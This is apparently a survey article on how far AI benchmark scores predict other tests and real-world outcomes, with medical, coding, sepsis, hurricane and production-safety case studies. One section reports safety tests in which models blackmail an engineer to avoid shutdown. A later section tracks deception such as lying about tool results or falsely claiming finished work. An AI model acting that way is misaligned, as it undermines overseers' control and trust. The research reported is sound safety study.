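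In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used data on 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and got their best predictions from two factors instead of one. In a test closer to what a developer needs, they took 27 newly released models and predicted each one's remaining scores using only five of its own scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points, which is close to the best anyone could expect from public scores, since running the same benchmark with different software can shift a model's result by more than five points. This error isn't directly comparable with the 10 points above, because a median doesn't reflect the size of the largest errors.

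### One ability, or many that rise together?

A dominant factor could arise in two ways that produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls them "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once.

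How well a general score predicts performance on a new task depends heavily on which explanation is right. Under the deep explanation, a high score suggests that a model will do well on a task nobody has tested, such as sorting a particular insurer's claims. Under the contingent explanation, the score predicts performance only on the kinds of task that developers have worked on.

Epoch AI finds weak evidence for the contingent explanation. The first component captures about half of the variation in its data. The second, which is only borderline significant, is higher for models that are good at operating computers and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Ho and colleagues see a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several of them score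 lower than predicted on one that involves images. A better test would be a benchmark of something models have never practised, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, dealt with unequal practice by giving every model the same amount. They first tested 61 open models, as released, on 24 benchmarks. Then, for each benchmark, they trained a copy of each model on up to 50,000 practice examples and tested it on questions held back from the training.

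Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, so two benchmarks disagreed on average about roughly 24% of model pairs before and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 before the training, compared with 0.84 after it. The first component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%.

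The two results are about the same, although the researchers call the agreement before training poor and Epoch AI calls its own correlations high. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.52 corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.71. That is enough to estimate a model's general standing, but two tests will disagree about which of two models is better roughly one time in four.

The training itself may have made the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each model, before the training, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. Among *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training (τ = 0.78), so the training seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the kind most buyers use, τ was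 only 0.51, so the evidence is less convincing.

For a buyer who plans to train a model on company data, the relevant ranking is the one measured after fine-tuning, and that ranking on one benchmark is a fair guide to rankings on others. If the buyer will use the model as supplied, its performance also depends on how well its earlier training prepared it for each task. Public benchmarks can then help draw up a shortlist, but the final choice needs a trial on the buyer's own tasks. None of the 61 models tested had more than 14 billion parameters, and some are as old as GPT-2, so the exact figures may not hold for today's strongest systems.

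### Leaked questions and targeted training

Preparation is most uneven under *contamination*, when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Contamination raises the score on the leaked test without a matching gain elsewhere. Targeted training and selective reporting produce the same pattern, which Ho and colleagues looked for in benchmarks released since 2024. They estimated each model's capability from nine benchmarks on which leading AI companies had publicly reported scores, and again from ten on which those companies had not.

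Capability was estimated to be 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, that would raise a score of 50% to about 56%. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the data don't establish that the reported scores are inflated, but they don't rule out a few points of inflation. An average over many benchmarks could also hide one that leaked badly, and if questions from both groups had leaked equally, the comparison would show no gap.

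Training towards a test had a much clearer effect in an experiment on safety. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests. The researchers then gave copies of it different extra training, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

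| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two versions did equally well on these tests but differed on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the version trained to give advice had the best overall result. Anthropic saw a similar difference between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was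 not trained on such dilemmas.

A conversion worked out before developers aimed at the test would be wrong afterwards, as with European fuel-consumption figures. The score alone wouldn't reveal the problem, since different kinds of training can produce the same 1%. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the developer trained on, or to have a test the developer hasn't used. Broader training can generalize further. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written around the test scenarios. However, Anthropic was studying its own models, and its audit is another test, so the experiment doesn't show how any of these versions would behave with customers.

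### Why safety scores agree less

Even without targeted training, safety tests are worse than capability tests at predicting one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models consistently. Correlations between tests of the same safety property, whether refusal, bias or the ability to recognise unsafe content, were often close to zero or negative.

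This is partly because safety involves trade-offs. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common factors in eight safety tests. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness was only 0.01.

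The first factor's 47% share in the safety data is close to the half that Epoch AI found for capability, though the methods differ. Capability and safety tests differ more clearly in the direction of their correlations. Every listed benchmark has a positive weight in Epoch AI's first component, so a better model tends to gain on all of them. In the safety data, models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones that looked harmful, which counts against them, and scores on the two kinds of test had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. One score still predicts the other, because a high score on one tends to go with a low score on the other, but averaging them would hide the difference between a model that refuses too little and one that refuses too much.

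Some safety scores also depend on capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three safety tests for AI agents on the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent can do well on this test either by refusing the task or by being unable to complete it. The same model came second from last on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. On R-Judge, where models review records of agents' actions, it recognised the smallest share of harmless records as harmless.

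When few models are tested, a correlation between two safety tests can arise by chance. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm using seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model samples from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

By contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds that refusals within one multilingual safety test, MultiJail, mostly follow a single factor, even though the requests involve different kinds of harm. This is consistent with the other results if refusal is only one of several tendencies that make up safety. A refusal test may therefore predict results on another refusal test well but predict honesty or an agent's behaviour with tools poorly. Desai and colleagues add that what counts as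 safe can depend on the user, the task and the standard applied, so weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that they are badly made.

### What tests have in common

Two tests can agree because they are built alike. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, predicted agreement more strongly than a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with other refusal tests. Agreement due to a shared format doesn't help predict how models behave in deployment, where users don't ask multiple-choice questions.

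Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts, scaffolding and computing power used in benchmarks often differ from those in real products, and that their capability score has the same weakness. Their formula could in principle include a deployment as another benchmark, with its own difficulty and slope. Estimating those two numbers would require graded results from several models in real use, because results from other benchmarks cannot determine them.

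## Capability scores against results with real users and real work

A few studies have graded AI systems both in tests and in real or near-real use, for medical advice, hospital alarms, programming and hurricane forecasts. Most found that the systems did much worse in use than in tests, but the causes differ.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ on ten medical cases, first alone and then with ordinary people using them. Three doctors wrote the cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers gave each full case to each model 60 times. They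 also recruited 1,298 people in the UK to play the patient and randomly assigned them to one of the models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
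| Ratio | about 0.36 at most | about 0.79 at most |

People with a chatbot were also worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so if chatbot users succeeded 33% of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 46% of the time. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

The score for identifying relevant conditions fell in two steps. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, down from 95%, largely because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Second, fewer than 35% of users' final answers included a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.2 conditions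 per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users were hardly better than chance at choosing among them, since 39% of the conditions in their final lists were correct. The first step reduced the score to 0.72 of its original level and the second reduced it to 0.50 of what remained, which gives the overall ratio of 0.36.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular medical benchmark. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people using the models did on the matching cases. In several instances, the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the cases.

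Tests with simulated patients were no better at predicting how real people would do. The researchers had another language model play the patient in 300 conversations, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, almost twice as often as real people. They also struggled with different cases than people did. A model playing a patient tends to pass on the facts it has, so a simulation like this can miss the problems that arise when real people leave facts out.

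The ratio of 0.36 isn't a reliable estimate for current chatbots, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants were also acting out a written case. Real patients would know their symptoms at first hand but might be frightened or in pain, so the ratio for them could be higher or lower.

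### Sepsis alarms in other hospitals

A score can also fall in deployment when the model's output is graded directly, with no user involved. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that uses patients' records to estimate their risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually grade such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

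Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. A University of Michigan team then tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The AUC was 0.63, and at the alarm setting the team examined, the model identified only 33% of patients with sepsis. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was about 40% to 50% of what Epic had reported.

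That loss does not predict how much another hospital should expect to lose. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. Some of this spread may come from how researchers scored the model. It recalculates a patient's risk repeatedly, and many researchers grade only the highest score from each stay, while others grade every prediction. Researchers also define sepsis differently.

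The design of the first version probably contributed too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a regression with fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula, even if its patients and record-keeping differed from those of the hospitals where the formula was developed. Epic released a second version in November 2022 that learns from each hospital's data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement, although the earlier tests were done at different hospitals.

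Even so, most of the second version's alarms could still be false, because the study found a low *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are correct. That share depends on how common sepsis is:

correct alarms / all alarms = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. In a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis, about 30% of alarms are correct, but in one where 2% have it, only about 14% are. The AUC is the same in both hospitals, so a buyer can't use it alone to work out how many alarms will be false.

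### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In a real project, someone submits the patch as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review any other (METR, 2026). The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told which patches came from AI.

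On average, about 56% of the models' patches passed the tests. The share that maintainers would merge was about 21%, which is 35 points lower and gives a ratio of 0.37. But the maintainers also rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which a project had once accepted. METR therefore divided the merge rates by 68%, the rate for human patches, which narrowed the gap to 24 points and raised the ratio to about 0.57. The lower ratio is the right one for estimating how many AI patches a project will accept as they stand, while the higher one is better for comparing AI patches with work people have already approved.

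Some rejected patches passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Models with almost the same test results could differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'.

These ratios apply to a model's first attempt. A human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, and METR expects better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The human patches in the sample also changed only about 17 lines on average. In an earlier comparison, METR's staff reviewed patches for 18 much harder tasks, where the average change was over 500 lines.

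It's also unclear whether the gap is stable enough for a ratio from these models to hold for the next one. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. If GPT-5 is left out because it didn't have the best score when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, so a different solution can work and still fail them. This seems to matter less on SWE-bench Verified. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

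### Do programmers finish sooner?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure whether AI tools save programmers time. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although both they and outside experts had expected it to save time. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

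That result is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

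Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps, those tasks make up only a third of the ones submitted, and the measured saving will be 17%. METR thinks developers probably do gain more from AI than they did in early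 2025, but it can't reliably estimate how much more.

### From more code to more software

Faster coding doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools were GitHub Copilot's autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer (Copilot, Claude and Codex) and agents that work alone (Copilot and Codex). The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes.

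| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so only a sixth of the percentage gain in commits reached releases. The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review code and prepare releases, and AI has sped up those steps much less. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two matter equally, a standard formula for combining them with that elasticity is

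output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort that goes into the later steps, both set to 1 before AI. Raising *A* to 2.8 raises output to only 1.24, and no amount of extra code can push it above 1.26. If *H* also doubles, output rises to 2.27. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the researchers' own model has several such steps in a row.

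Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so some of the measured gain may come from other changes they made at the time.

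*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46.

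The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company responded mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

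The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sharp drop in quality, but reversals miss faults nobody has noticed, and with fewer people reading the code, such faults may stay hidden longer. He and colleagues add that reversals don't measure whether the code will be hard to maintain.

The study also shows why a benchmark gain is hard to trace to a company's output. Anthropic released three new Claude models during the period, and programmers regarded two of them as large advances. Output rose after each release, but the researchers found an equally large effect for a made-up release in August 2025. Developers were using AI more every month, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that growth from the effect of better models.

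The gain also varied within the company. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, gained so little in the first trial.

### The same measure or a different one

When a system does worse in deployment than in a test, an evaluator can look for the cause by repeating the test's measurement in the deployment. The Michigan team did this with Epic's first sepsis model, calculating the same statistic on their own patients. They got a lower number, so the test result had not transferred. Training on local data is a sensible remedy for that.

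The rejected patches in METR's merge study passed the tests, but the maintainers also cared about readability and side effects that the tests didn't cover. The test score could be accurate for what it measured and still overstate how much code a project would accept. Similarly, a benchmark could predict exactly how well a model writes code without predicting how many programs a company releases. There is also no reason to expect a fixed relationship between the share of problems a model solves alone and the time it saves an expert who already knows the project. In these cases, a larger or more varied set of test problems won't help, and the evaluator needs to measure something closer to the outcome that matters.

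The medical chatbots had both problems. Their accuracy fell from 95% to 69% on the same cases because users described them incompletely. A developer could measure that loss by testing on real people's messages. The further fall to under 35% reflects what users concluded from the advice, which no test of the model alone can measure.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting shows how well results can transfer when the test closely matches the deployment. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones predicts a storm's path, strength and size. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*) settled the model's design using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024, training it each time only on data from before the test year. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for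 the European weather centre's main system, the leading one for storm tracks.

The US National Hurricane Center then scored the model's live forecasts in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's track forecasts were slightly more accurate than the center's own in the Atlantic at 12 to 72 hours ahead, and more accurate in the eastern Pacific at 48 to 120 hours. In 2026, its track errors through September 6 were up to 30% smaller than the center's at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google has updated the model since the test, but *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes the original and its successor, WeatherNext 2, as extremely similar in performance. It describes the newest version's gains on tracks as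 relatively small.

The model's error changed more between the test and real use than its lead over its rivals did. TechSpot reported that the model's five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025 had a preliminary average error of 165 nautical miles (306 km). That is a third more than in the test, but the test covered different storms in several oceans, and some storms are harder to predict than others.

The NHC allows for this by comparing each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour:

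skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline is off by 20 knots of wind speed and the forecast by 12, the skill is 40%. If a difficult season raises those errors to 30 and 18 knots, the skill is still 40%. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's errors on storm strength were 40% to 50% above their five-year average at the longer ranges, but the baseline's errors rose by even more, and skill stayed near its record high. An AI company could use a baseline in the same way by running one old model both in its tests and on a small share of real traffic, then reporting how much better the new model does in each.

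The hurricane model's results probably transferred so well because the test reproduced the conditions of use. The model received the same kind of weather data in both settings. Because its forecasts arrive about six and a half hours late, the researchers tested forecasts that had started six hours earlier and adjusted them to the storm's latest position. They followed the NHC's scoring rules, which compare models only on cases where all of them made a forecast. Feedback is also fast, since the NHC issues a forecast for each storm every six hours and can check it within five days. Forecasts also don't change a storm's course, whereas people change what they ask a chatbot once they learn what it can do.

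A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Local 10 describes a newer AI model from the European weather centre that showed great promise in predicting the tracks of storms in 2025 but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple baseline. In August 2026 the centre added a correction that cut the strength errors for 2025 storms to a third of what they had been, but it hasn't yet extended the correction to the sets of multiple forecasts that forecasters rely on most.

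Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped back and forth between runs. The National Hurricane Center moved its own forecast gradually, and James Franklin, a former branch chief there, thought the center's forecast settled on the right track sooner. Officials who must order an evacuation days ahead may prefer a steadier forecast even if its average error is slightly larger.

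## Safety forecasts checked against production traffic

In 2024 Chan proposed judging AI evaluators by how well they predict a model's test results. In a *prediction evaluation*, the evaluators get a model's results on one set of tests and a description of some further tests. They predict how the model will do on the further tests, and a judge compares their predictions with the actual results.

Chan's main example is a regulator deciding whether to license a model. The regulator writes new tests of the same kinds of task, with more varied inputs. The developer's staff, working in a monitored setting where they can't run the model, then predict whether it will succeed at each test. If they are right only about half the time, the regulator has reason to demand more testing or withhold approval. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such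 as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it. But a regulator who penalised only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate, so Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction too.

Chan raises two doubts about the idea. A developer unsure how far its results generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. And if everyone predicts badly, scoring one developer's predictions reveals little about that developer. Both doubts matter less for predictions about deployment, because nobody can run the deployment before release, and knowing the usual size of the error helps anyone who has to rely on the next forecast.

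### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind against real ChatGPT traffic. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from an older model's recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
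4. The researchers fix the instructions for an automated grader and record the share of replies it flags in each category. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Because the messages are a random sample, the flagged share estimates the prevalence of unsafe replies directly, with no need to convert a score on hard prompts into a real rate. The estimate weights the new model's rate of unsafe replies to each kind of request by that kind's share of the old traffic. The forecast can still be wrong if people ask the new model for different things.

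The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work. The grader also read the model's chain of thought when judging these nine. The study simulated only one reply per conversation, but simulating several turns in early trials did not noticeably improve the estimates.

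The forecast and the measured production rate can agree and both be wrong, because the same grader produced them. If the grader misses half of all harassment, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies can match a measured 10 when the true figure is 20. False alarms matter even more for rare behaviours. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the whole measured rate for self-harm.

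### A translation factor for hate

For comparison, the researchers also forecast GPT-5.4's real rates from its scores on OpenAI's usual hard prompts. They converted the scores to real rates using a log-log line for each category, fitted to the three earlier models. The hate category shows how unstable the relation between scores and real rates can be.

| Model | Unsafe on hard prompts | Real rate per 100,000 | Real rate divided by test percentage |
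|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 6.8 |

The test rate and the real rate moved in the same direction at every release, rising, then falling, then rising again. The models ranked differently on the two rates, though. GPT-5 had the second-worst test rate but the lowest real rate, and GPT-5.4 had the third-worst test rate but the highest real rate. The ratio of real rate to test rate changed almost ninefold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

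A line through the first three models has a slope α of about 0.16, so doubling the test rate raises the predicted real rate by only about 12%. The test rate nearly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the line's prediction rises only from about 16 to 19 per 100,000 (18.6 in the study's own calculation). The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 39.0, which is 2.1 times the line's forecast and 1.6 times the simulation's forecast of 25.1.

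Applying GPT-5.2's ratio would have given 48, closer than either. But GPT-5's ratio would have given less than 6, and the data available before release didn't show which ratio to use.

The next table gives GPT-5.4's real rate in each category that the hard prompts cover, along with three forecasts of that rate. The last column gives the simplest forecast, that the rate will stay the same as GPT-5.2's. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

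| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Line from hard prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
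| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The line's predictions were least accurate where models gave no unsafe answers in the test. GPT-5.4 gave none to the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, one-sixteenth of the real rate. On extremism, none of the four models gave an unsafe answer in the test, although the real rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

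Across these nine categories, the median forecast from the line was off by a factor of about 1.9. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates, which requires no testing, was off by about 1.4, so a developer would have done better to ignore the hard-prompt scores than to convert them with the line. The simulation's median error was about 1.5.

### Better on direction than on level

A developer may only need to know which problems will get worse. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared the old and new models' rates in simulation and, separately, their scores on the hard prompts. This covered three releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7.

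Three of the hard prompts' six errors were ties on extremism, where every model scored zero. The study counts a tie as wrong, which is reasonable for a developer who needs an answer. In the ten cases where the hard prompts predicted a change, the gap was much smaller, with the hard prompts right seven times and the simulation nine. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

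The rates themselves are harder to predict. Across 60 forecasts, covering all 20 behaviours at three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate well with the outcome, because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 if GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. Both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

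The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 behaviours changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was on eight of them. It was closer on three of the nine that changed less. Developers most want to know about the large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 on every behaviour in the first group. Developers also can't tell which behaviours belong in which group until after release.

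### How one number changed the result

Before looking at any real GPT-5.4 data, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates over all 20 behaviours. They scored each forecast by its *negative log-likelihood*:

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the real rate. The loss is lowest when p equals q. When both rates are small, missing by a given factor adds loss in proportion to how common the behaviour is. A twofold miss on a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies therefore adds 100 times as much loss as a twofold miss on one that occurs three times, so most of the average added loss comes from a few common behaviours.

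The study found no overall advantage for the simulation over using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time. The simulation's most damaging error was on *fabricated facts*, where a model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. It forecast 127 per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's rate was 268 and GPT-5.4's was 322. The average would have favoured the simulation if this behaviour had been excluded. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, forecasting 198 when GPT-5.4's rate was 207 and GPT-5.2's had been only 65. Excluding that behaviour would have made the average favour the old rates much more strongly.

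The result also depended on when the researchers calculated it. They filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, which they say was before release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts against.

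| Forecasts | Behaviours on which the simulation beat GPT-5.2's rates | p | Categories on which it beat the line from hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
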